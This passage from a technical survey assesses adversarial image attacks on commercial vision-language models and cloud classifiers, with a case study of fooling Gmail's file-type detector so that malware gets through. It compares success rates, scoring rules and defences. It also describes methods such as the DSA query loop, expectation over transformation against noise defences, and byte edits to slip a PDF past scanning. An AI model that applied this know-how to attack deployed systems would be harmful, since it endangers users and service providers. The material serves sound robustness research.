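M-Attack misleads Claude 3.5 more than half the time, but gets it to produce the attacker's chosen content only 7% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but reporting only one would make the attack seem much stronger or weaker. SGHA-Attack is about 1.3 times as successful as M-Attack by the first measure and 3.7 times as successful by the second.

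The relevant figure depends on the attacker's aim. For stopping a content filter from recognising a picture, any wrong description may be enough, so the 52% rate applies. Making a product photograph pass for a particular rival brand requires the target description, which M-Attack would usually fail to produce. Assuming that every picture that produced the target also counts as misleading, about one in seven of M-Attack's misleading pictures produced the target, compared with about two in five for SGHA-Attack.

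The gap between misleading the model and producing the target is smaller on GPT-4o. M-Attack misled it with 87% of pictures and produced the target with 47%, while SGHA-Attack reached 97% and 79%. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 iterations, SGHA-Attack's gap was wide again, at 61% and 20%.

Other researchers tested M-Attack on Claude 3.5 with the same budget and got different rates again:

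| Tested by | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | At least one target keyword | 31% |
| Li and colleagues | Description similar to the target's | 29% |
| Li and colleagues | Every target keyword | 3% |
| Yao and colleagues | Description similar to the target's | 12.4% |
| Yao and colleagues | Similar, with no warning about the picture | 9.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any misleading answer | 52% |
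| Wang and colleagues | Answer matches the target text | 7% |

The scoring doesn't explain all of the difference. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used nearly the same similarity rule, yet one rate is more than twice the other. They used different target pictures, and some are probably easier to hit than others, as some target labels are in attacks on classifiers. Reported rates also differ for GPT-5, where Yao and colleagues measured 73.8% for M-Attack and Zhao and colleagues measured between 93% and 98%, depending on the reasoning effort.

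### What the judge accepts

In the similarity test that most of these studies use, the service describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are. The attack succeeds if the score is above 0.3 (or at least 0.3, in the tests by Yao and colleagues), which is a low threshold. On GPT-4o, 95% of M-Attack's pictures passed, but only 82% of the descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords, so at least 13 of the 95 successes mentioned none of them.

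The keywords show more clearly how much control the attacker has. If the target shows a child eating cake, the keywords might be "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-4o, 54% of the descriptions reached the threshold of half the keywords, and 13% had them all. M-Attack-V2 does better, but on Claude Sonnet 5.5, where its success rate was 97%, only 48% of the descriptions had every keyword. On the GPT-6 models, between 16% and 20% did.

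#### How often would plain noise succeed?

A picture with random noise of the same size would show how often a judge reports a success by accident. The weakest attacks are a rough substitute. AttackVLM, an older attack that matches whole pictures on one encoder, used the full budget of 16/255, but its success rate under the similarity rule was only 0% to 5% on every commercial service that Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested. Accidental matches and general damage to the picture therefore can't explain targeted success rates of 50% or more.

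On the loosest keyword measure, which requires only one target keyword in the description, AttackVLM's baseline rate was 11% to 18% in the newer tests, compared with 4% to 9% in 2025. A rate of 30% on this measure may therefore be much less impressive than it looks.

The baseline success rate matters most for untargeted attacks, because a service can describe the same picture differently each time, and strong noise can spoil a picture without any optimisation. MF-ii never produced its target on the three services that Wang and colleagues tested, but at 16/255 it misled Claude 3.5 on 19% of pictures. M-Attack misled Claude 3.5 on 52%, and up to 19 of those percentage points might not require a skilful attack.

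This also makes GDA's results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that GDA misled GPT-4o with 80.0% of pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 66.8% and GPT-5.4 with 81.7%, again as judged by a language model. The weakest attack in the comparison, which derives from the 2023 work on Bard, reached 53.3% on GPT-5.4. The 28-point difference is good evidence that GDA is the stronger attack, but without a noise control it isn't clear how many of GDA's other successes come from optimisation.

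Zhang and colleagues also tried GDA on 100 chest X-rays and report that it succeeded on 61% with GPT-4.1, where success is described as a misdiagnosis among four categories. A reader would need the error rate on the unaltered X-rays to interpret that figure, since two of the categories, lung opacity and COVID-19, are hard to tell apart even without an attack.

#### Who runs the tests

Most of these figures come from researchers presenting a new attack, which nearly always ranks first in their tables. They may have tuned rival attacks less carefully or run them with parts missing. When Zhao and colleagues tried SGHA-Attack on six newer services, it succeeded on only 1% to 4% of pictures, about the same rate as AttackVLM.

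That retest isn't a fair test of SGHA-Attack. Wang and colleagues hadn't released the generated target pictures, so Zhao and colleagues used the official code's fallback, the target photograph itself. Wang and colleagues had also combined their method with M-Attack's for commercial services, whereas the retest averaged the official objective over three encoders. The retest does show that the published code isn't enough to reproduce a strong attack on newer services.

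The retests of M-Attack are more useful, because rival researchers had no reason to exaggerate its success. In the SGHA-Attack study, it still produced the target on 47% of pictures with GPT-4o. In the PSI study, it passed the similarity test on more than 70% with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4. The attack clearly works, although its claimed success rate of over 90% depends on the scoring and the targets.

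### Is the target visible in the picture?

When a model describes a faint horse in an attacked picture, the added noise may contain a visible horse shape. Yao and colleagues amplified the noise that M-Attack had added to a picture of shoes and found patterns resembling a giraffe, which was the target. AnyAttack, the generator-based attack, left an outline of the whole animal. GPT-5's description of another AnyAttack picture mentioned a horse and included the word "overlaid". The similarity test can count such an answer as a success, even though it reveals to the user that somebody altered the picture.

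Yao and colleagues therefore separately count successes where the service gives no such warning. For each service, the table gives the ordinary success rate, then the rate of success without a warning.

| Service | AnyAttack | M-Attack | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% / 11.2% | 73.8% / 54.5% | 78.6% / 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% / 20.8% | 71.4% / 64.3% | 75.8% / 71.5% |
| Grok-4 | 26.6% / 19.4% | 77.9% / 70.0% | 81.4% / 75.0% |
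| Claude 3.5 | 7.0% / 3.9% | 12.4% / 9.8% | 21.8% / 15.2% |

GPT-5 gave a warning in about a quarter of M-Attack's successes, and Gemini and Grok in about a tenth. These warnings help only if someone reads them, because an automated filter that searches the description for certain words would miss them.

People often miss the changes, even at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues showed participants a mixture of clean and altered pictures and asked which were altered. At 16/255, participants recognised 42% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures as altered and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognised 27.4% and wrongly suspected 6.9%. These participants were looking for changes, so an ordinary user would probably notice fewer.

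A second study by the same group ranks four attacks by how altered their pictures look, but it doesn't show how many pictures would pass unnoticed. Participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures and 84% of the AnyAttack ones. Since everyone had to choose exactly half, the four rates must average 50%, however visible the changes are.

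Neither study asked people what they saw in the pictures, which would better test whether the model makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Another useful control would be to overlay the target photograph faintly on the original, within the same perturbation limit and without optimisation. If the services described the target just as often, the attack would amount to blending the two pictures.

That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because AnyAttack's changes are much easier to see than M-Attack-V2's, yet it succeeded on 28% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 60% for M-Attack-V2.

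### Does ordinary image processing stop the attack?

Resizing or recompression could erase changes of one or two levels, but changes of up to 16 levels are more likely to survive. When Zhao and colleagues saved their altered pictures as JPEG files at a common quality setting before sending them, the success rate fell from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. It hardly changed on Claude 3.7 (67% without compression and 68% with it).

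DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, did much better. At a mild setting, the attack success rate was 72% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. At a strong setting it was at most 8% on all three, but at that strength the defence nearly generates a new picture, which could also remove details that the user needs. Yao and colleagues found that DiffPure cut PSI's success rate on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 34.2%. An attacker who expected DiffPure could include it in the optimisation, so these results may overstate the protection.

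The adversarially trained encoder FARE gave less protection against these attacks than its white-box results might suggest. It was trained at 4/255 and blocked every exact-output attack at that budget. In tests by Yao and colleagues, M-Attack at 16/255 succeeded on 53.2% of pictures against BLIP-2 with FARE, compared with 82.4% against the undefended MiniGPT-4. This doesn't conflict with the white-box results, because the budget was four times as large as in FARE's training and the goal was looser.

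### How these tests compare with exact-output attacks

At a budget of 16/255, each colour value can take 33 levels, compared with three at 1/255. Success on the services drops quickly as the budget shrinks. The table gives similarity-based success rates from the studies' tests of different budgets, so some figures at 16/255 differ from those above.

| Attack and service | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
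|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2, Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues call all the attacks weak on the GPT-6 models at 4/255, which is true on average. But at a success rate of 13%, an attacker who can use any picture needs only about eight attempts, each costing a few cents at most. Neither study tested perturbation budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, where attacks on open models had needed thousands of iterations.

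The goals differ even more than the budgets. Under every scoring rule in these studies, a description in the service's own words can count as a success. A 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could make it write an exact sentence such as "Please reset your password". Success rates drop steeply when all the keywords must match instead of one, which suggests, consistent with the earlier results on target precision, that exact sentences would transfer much less often.

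That difference in goals also helps explain why these attacks succeed on hidden models, while the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues hardly transferred between open models even with no perturbation limit. M-Attack only has to make the vision component misidentify the image's content, and different vision components have all learned to recognise objects such as giraffes.

The attack method also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised the output of complete models instead of matching encoder features, and success rates vary widely even among attacks that match features. In the 2025 tests on GPT-4o, AttackVLM succeeded on 2% of pictures and M-Attack on 95%, with the same budget. Before M-Attack, a tester could have taken AttackVLM's 2% as evidence that GPT-4o was robust. The GPT-6 models' lower rates deserve the same caution, especially since Zhao and colleagues tested the models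 at one point in time and vendors can change them without notice.

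## Judging cloud classifiers and production pipelines

A test on a hosted service measures the whole system, including the parts around the model. An image that fooled the model in the laboratory may fail on the service because another part altered the image, detected it, or ended the attacker's search early. Tests on cloud image classifiers, which return labels instead of sentences, and one attack on Gmail show how much these other parts matter.

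### What surrounds the model

| Part of the service | How it can break an attack |
|---|---|
| Resizing | Discards or blends the colour values that the attacker changed |
| JPEG compression | Smooths away fine patterns |
| 8-bit rounding | Removes changes smaller than one level |
| Other detectors | Catch the input even when the model gets it wrong |
| Rate limits and prices | Make a long series of queries slow or expensive |
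| Hidden scores | Leave the attacker unable to see partial progress |
| Silent updates | Replace the model that the attacker prepared for |

Resizing can undo far more of an attack than rounding does. If a service shrinks a photograph from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 224 by 224 with simple bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, the model receives information from at most about 5% of the original pixels. Most of an attacker's changes are therefore wasted if they are spread over the whole photograph. An attacker who knows how the service resizes images can change only the pixels that it uses.

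*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites earlier work in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective if the attacker had not allowed for it. Attacks designed with the preprocessing in mind overcame it easily. The protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing the preprocessing, which is often easy to guess because few input sizes and resizing methods are in common use.

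Hiding a classifier's scores makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether the search is working. If an attack lowers the score for "horse" from 0.95 to 0.55, an attacker who sees the scores knows that the search is going well. If the service returns only the top label, it returns "horse" both times, and the attacker learns nothing until the label changes.

An unannounced update can make a published result outdated by leaving the system more or less vulnerable than it was when tested. It can also make an attack in progress fail, because the responses collected so far came from the old model.

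### Transfer to Google Cloud Vision

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) is a large study of transfer attacks in real computer vision settings. Several smaller tests of class-targeted attacks used Google Cloud Vision and judged success in much the same way. The service returns a list of labels, ten in two of the tests, and the attack succeeds if the target is anywhere on the list. Google's labels don't exactly match the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the testers also accept labels with a similar meaning.

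*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) compares a new attack, M3D, with an older one, TTP, on five target classes at 16/255. It uses 100 pictures from each attack.

| Target class | M3D | TTP |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 61% | 25% |
| Street sign | 47% | 26% |
| Goose | 37% | 4% |
| Grey owl | 24% | 0% |
| Parachute | 23% | 4% |

M3D did better on every class, but its success rate for bulldogs was more than twice its rate for parachutes. The scoring probably explains part of that gap. The label "dog" counted as a success for the bulldog target, and ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so this target was much broader than "parachute". Testing only bulldogs and street signs would have made the service look far more vulnerable.

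The choice of attack matters even more. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports that, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, the targeted success rate was 8.2% for PGD and 48.6% for a new attack called DRA. In another test with ResNet-50, Qin and colleagues got the target onto Google's list for 232 of 500 pictures with an existing method, and for 342 (68.4%) after adding their reverse perturbation. Someone who tried only PGD might have concluded that Google's classifier resisted targeted transfer.

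*Everywhere Attack* (2025) offers one reason why targeted attacks fail to transfer. Two classifiers may rely on different parts of a picture to recognize the same object, so a pattern that strongly affects the surrogate can lie where it has little effect on the other model. The attack therefore puts a copy of the target in each region of the picture. Adding this method to existing attacks also made them more successful against Google's service, although the service remained much harder to fool than the open classifiers in the same study.

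A target label eighth on a list of ten counts as a success in these tests but would not affect an application that reads only the first label. For such an application, the success rates are best read as upper estimates. It would also help to know how often the target label appears for unaltered pictures, especially when it is as common as "dog".

### Searching with queries

An attacker who can query the service can improve a picture step by step. When the service returns scores, the simplest method is to make a small random change and keep it if the correct label's score falls. The SimBA attack does this with a fixed set of patterns, adding or subtracting one at a time.

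Other attacks estimate the gradient from the answers. The direct way to do this is to raise one colour value slightly, record how much the score changes, and repeat for every other value. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes about 150,000 queries for a single gradient. At $1 per thousand requests and one second per answer, one iteration would cost $150 and take 42 hours. Practical versions therefore measure how the score changes along a few random directions. The Bandits attack also reuses its previous estimate, because the gradient usually changes little from one step to the next.

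If the service returns only its top label, the attacker can start with a picture of something else, which already has a wrong label, and make it look more like the original while keeping the label wrong. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, estimate that these attacks need 10,000 to a million queries per picture, depending on the method. They found that commercial services charge $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests and allow 120 to 1,800 requests a minute. At those prices, 100,000 queries would cost $30 to $150, and they would take 14 hours at the strictest limit.

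### Why laboratory success rates come out too high

Published query attacks often do much better than this, with success rates above 95% in fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, which they brought to the ICLR conference in 2025, argue that many of these rates are too high. Most researchers run the attack against a model on their own computer and promise not to look inside it, but their test code gives the attack advantages that it wouldn't have against a real service. Wu and colleagues name three mistakes:

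1. **The changes skip compression.** The attack alters the numbers that go straight into the network. A real attacker usually uploads a JPEG file, and the compression may discard part of the change.
2. **The changes come after resizing.** This tells the attacker the model's input size. It also makes the search easier, because a small picture has far fewer colour values than the original photograph.
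3. **The pixel values are impossible.** The Bandits attack doesn't keep values between 0 and 255. A model on the researcher's computer accepts a negative brightness without complaint, but a cloud service doesn't.

They find such mistakes in several widely used attacks, including SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack, and in papers as recent as 2025. The mistakes are largely due to convenience, since the programming library PyTorch requires pictures of equal size and accepts any number as a pixel value. Testing on a real service also costs about $1,000 for 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each.

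To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, at ε = 0.05 (almost 13/255), with and without the steps that a service adds. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% either way. Square Attack and Bandits succeeded much less often when they had to alter the full-sized photograph before compression and resizing. Bandits did worse because resizing ignores many of the original pixels, and changing an ignored pixel doesn't affect the score, so its estimated gradient is zero.

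The "cloud API" in this comparison seems to have been DeepAPI, a service that Wu and colleagues built around three well-known open classifiers. Because both versions use the same kinds of model, the comparison is a good test of the pipeline, but it doesn't measure how robust Google's or Amazon's models are.

Their other argument is about speed. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service takes half a second to two seconds per query, so an attack with 1,000 queries takes 8 to 33 minutes per picture. Attacking many pictures at once makes this less of an obstacle, and Wu and colleagues publish a tool for doing this.

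### Combining a surrogate with queries

The attack by Shen and colleagues avoids the mistakes on that list, at least in its final test, because it ran against four commercial services: AWS, Azure, Baidu and Tencent. It needs only the top label. Each round of the attack, called DSA, works like this:

1. Add a little random noise to the original photograph.
2. Pick one surrogate, favouring those whose pictures have fooled the service before.
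3. Choose at random how large the change may be. The upper limit is the size of the smallest change that has worked so far.
4. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate, starting from the noisy photograph.
5. Send the result to the service, and keep it if the label is wrong and the change is smaller than before.

The attacker computes all gradients on their own computer, so each round uses just one query. The noise and the changing surrogate make every attempt different, and the attacker learns from the service's answers which attempts transfer. After 100 rounds per surrogate, the attacker switches to an ordinary label-only search to try to shrink the change further.

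Shen and colleagues gave each attack at most 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows results for changes of up to 16/255 and includes HybridAttack, the second-best attack on most of these services, for comparison.

| Service | DSA: success | DSA: average queries | HybridAttack: success | HybridAttack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 70% | 335 | 50% | 519 |
| Azure | 90% | 133 | 70% | 309 |
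| Baidu | 85% | 168 | 65% | 362 |
| Tencent | 90% | 108 | 60% | 403 |

The averages overstate how many queries a successful attack needs, because every failure counts as 1,000 queries. On AWS, DSA failed on six of the 20 pictures, which accounts for 6,000 of its roughly 6,700 queries. The 14 successes took about 49 queries each. The same calculation gives 36 on Azure, 21 on Baidu and 9 on Tencent. At the highest price, 49 queries cost about seven cents, and even the strictest rate limit that Shen and colleagues found would delay them by less than a minute.

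With only twenty pictures per service, a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The result is still strong evidence that hiding the weights and scores doesn't protect a classifier from an attacker who only wants it to make an error. The critique by Wu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they tested searches without a surrogate, which rely entirely on queries.

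The tests on commercial services seem to have been untargeted. Any change in the service's main category counted as a success, and Shen and colleagues left targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs for future work. They tried both kinds of attack on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, using one surrogate trained on none of the target's training data. At 16/255, DSA caused an error on 95% to 98% of pictures, depending on the target model, but it produced a chosen label on only 31% to 54%, even with up to 4,000 queries.

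### What defences do to black-box attacks

Shen and colleagues also ran DSA against defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. These attacks were untargeted, with changes of up to 16/255 and at most 4,000 queries.

| Defence | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5 |
| Blocking series of similar queries (Blacklight) | 100% | 4.6 |
| Adding random noise to each picture | 99.2% | 42 |
| Compressing and rebuilding each picture (ComDefend) | 72.8% | 1,136 |
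| Adversarial training | 9.0% | 3,647 |
| Adversarial training, with a similarly trained surrogate | 56.3% | 1,759 |

The Blacklight defense stores earlier queries and looks for near-copies, which step-by-step searches usually produce. Under an ℓ2 limit, it cut the success rates of three older attacks from nearly 100% to zero. It had no effect on DSA, whose attempts differ from one another. An attack that needs only four or five queries also leaves very little to detect.

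Adversarial training was the only defence in the table that stopped most attacks. *RobustBlack* finds the same on ImageNet at a much smaller budget, 4/255. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks against eight defences and counted any change of label as a success. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.39% of pictures against an ordinary classifier and on 2.17% against one trained with a fairly simple adversarial method from 2020. Newer defences brought progressively smaller improvements.

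They blame the usual way of testing for making black-box attacks seem so powerful. Researchers have mostly tested new attacks with large budgets on models not trained to resist them. They also find that classifiers built to withstand AutoAttack hold up well against black-box attacks, so a white-box result is a reasonable guide to black-box robustness.

The protection weakens once the attacker uses a robust surrogate too. In the table, adding one adversarially trained surrogate raised DSA's success from 9.0% to 56.3%. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where robust surrogates raised success by an average of 6.49 percentage points. Against the most robust models, the success rate of an attack called BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Djilani and colleagues point out that every robust model released to the public also gives attackers a better surrogate. None of the top 20 defences on the leaderboard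 they checked had accounted for this.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, argue that adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary between labels in a way that helps attackers who search with labels alone. The gain in robustness may therefore be much smaller than a white-box test suggests. DSA's results offer some support, since the attack still succeeded on 61.2% of pictures against the adversarially trained classifier when the limit was on the ℓ2 size of the change instead of on each colour value. A provider that cites adversarial training as a defence should therefore say which kind of change its model can withstand.

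### The file-type model in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, tests an attack on a working product, Gmail, which scans attachments for malware in stages. A quick check first looks for the signatures of known malware. File-type detectors then classify the file and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that Google has released as open source. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

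The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the public version and confirmed it by sending samples and comparing the behaviour. Because the weights were identical, anyone could have computed gradients for a component of Gmail, even though the rest of the system was hidden. The researchers had Gmail's permission and sent the malware only to their own accounts.

#### How many bytes had to change

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most, tries replacement values, and keeps the best. The researchers tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika could identify. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of the files.

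Many of those files would no longer have opened, because some bytes have to keep their values. A PDF normally begins with a fixed code. The researchers therefore restricted the attack to places where the content doesn't matter, such as comments, file names inside archives, and unused fields. They attacked seven common formats this way, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

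The 90% is the rate for fooling Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail. For the whole pipeline, the researchers report a proof of concept in which Gmail delivered a message with one malicious PDF. They chose a sample that popular virus scanners didn't recognise, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it. They also had to fool an older file-type tool and remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner.

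Without its extension, the file may not open on the recipient's computer. The researchers' PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. So the other parts of the pipeline made the attack harder and less useful, but they didn't stop it.

#### Defences that failed

The obvious fix was to run a different model in Gmail from the public one. The researchers tried several versions of this, always assuming that the attacker knew the method and could train similar models.

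When the target was a retrained model of the same design, the success rate at ten bytes fell from at least 90% to 35%. An attacker who trained several such surrogate models and fooled them all at once brought the rate most of the way back up. Using a different network design protected the target somewhat more than retraining did, and so did reading the bytes from secret positions in the file. An attacker with enough surrogates (the researchers trained up to 4,096) still succeeded more than 90% of the time against secret positions. The attacker could reduce the work by sending test files to the service and using its answers to narrow down the positions.

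Adversarial training did poorly here. Training a model on changes of up to ten bytes lowered its ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97%, which is a large drop for a system that sorts billions of files. Training on changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. In each case, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

#### The fix that Google deployed

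The successful defence scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the model, in blocks of 16, using a secret key and a single round of the encryption standard AES. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who knows this design but not the key cannot predict how changing a byte will change the model's input.

Ordinary AES uses at least ten rounds, and its output looks random, so the model would have nothing to learn from. One round keeps enough of the pattern for the model to learn from. It adds less than a microsecond per file, and the researchers describe its effect on accuracy as small.

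To test the defense, the researchers gave the attacker 512 surrogate models, each with its own key. Changing 50 bytes fooled the defended model only 20% of the time, and some of those cases may have been ordinary classification errors. Google has put the defended model into Gmail, so the production model no longer matches the public one, and the researchers say that none of their attacks still work on it.

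Attackers can exceed the 20% by changing more than 50 bytes. They have little reason not to, since nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and most common formats leave room for more than 1,000 free changes near the start of the file. With enough changes, even random ones can mislead the defended model. The model also remains vulnerable to an attacker who obtains the key or who searches by querying Gmail directly. The researchers aimed only to make Magika no longer the weakest part of the pipeline.

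### Random noise as a defence

Gmail uses the same key for every file. A service could instead change every input at random, leaving no fixed secret to discover. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, adding random noise to each picture just before the model processed it. The attacker had all the weights but didn't know about the noise.

Without noise, their strongest untargeted attack at 8/255 reduced the model's average caption score from 100.3 to 1.1 and its accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.6% to zero. Adding noise raised performance to levels they call comparable with those of robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. Robust models' scores vary widely, however. Under the same attack, LLaVA's average caption score was 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with their preferred robust encoder.

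The proposed explanation is that the attack relies on a precise combination of small changes to the picture, which further random changes disrupt. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for attacked pictures and those for the clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71. For a robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little damage to undo and hardly changed it.

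#### An attacker who expects the noise

An attacker who knows about the noise can include it in the search. Instead of maximising the loss L for one picture, the attack maximises the average over K noisy copies,

(1/K) · Σ L(x + δ + nₖ)

where each nₖ is a fresh sample of noise. This method, called expectation over transformation, is the same averaging that the adapted AutoAttack uses against classifiers with a random component. A change that works for only one sample adds little to the average, so the search favours changes that survive most of them.

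Malik and colleagues ran this attack with a range of noise that covered the noise in the defence. The undefended model still did much better with noise than without it. This is stronger evidence than the test against an unsuspecting attacker, but its strength depends on K and the length of the search. When K is small, the average gradient is noisy, and the attack may fail for that reason alone. A tester could check for this by raising K and the number of iterations until the damage stops growing.

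They don't claim that the defence is secure, and they say that the improvement doesn't extend to a fully adaptive attacker with complete access. They call noise a practical black-box defence, even though their attacker has the weights and lacks knowledge only of the processing around the model.

The attacks were also untargeted. Noise may reduce the success rate of an exact-output attack more, because every token has to be right, but that would need to be tested separately.

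The CIFAR-10 results give a reason for caution, because random noise made DSA use about nine times as many queries but lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. Compared with the attackers in the LLaVA test, DSA had twice the perturbation budget and a much simpler model to fool. It could also try a picture on the defended system, see that it had failed, and send another, which the LLaVA attackers could not do.
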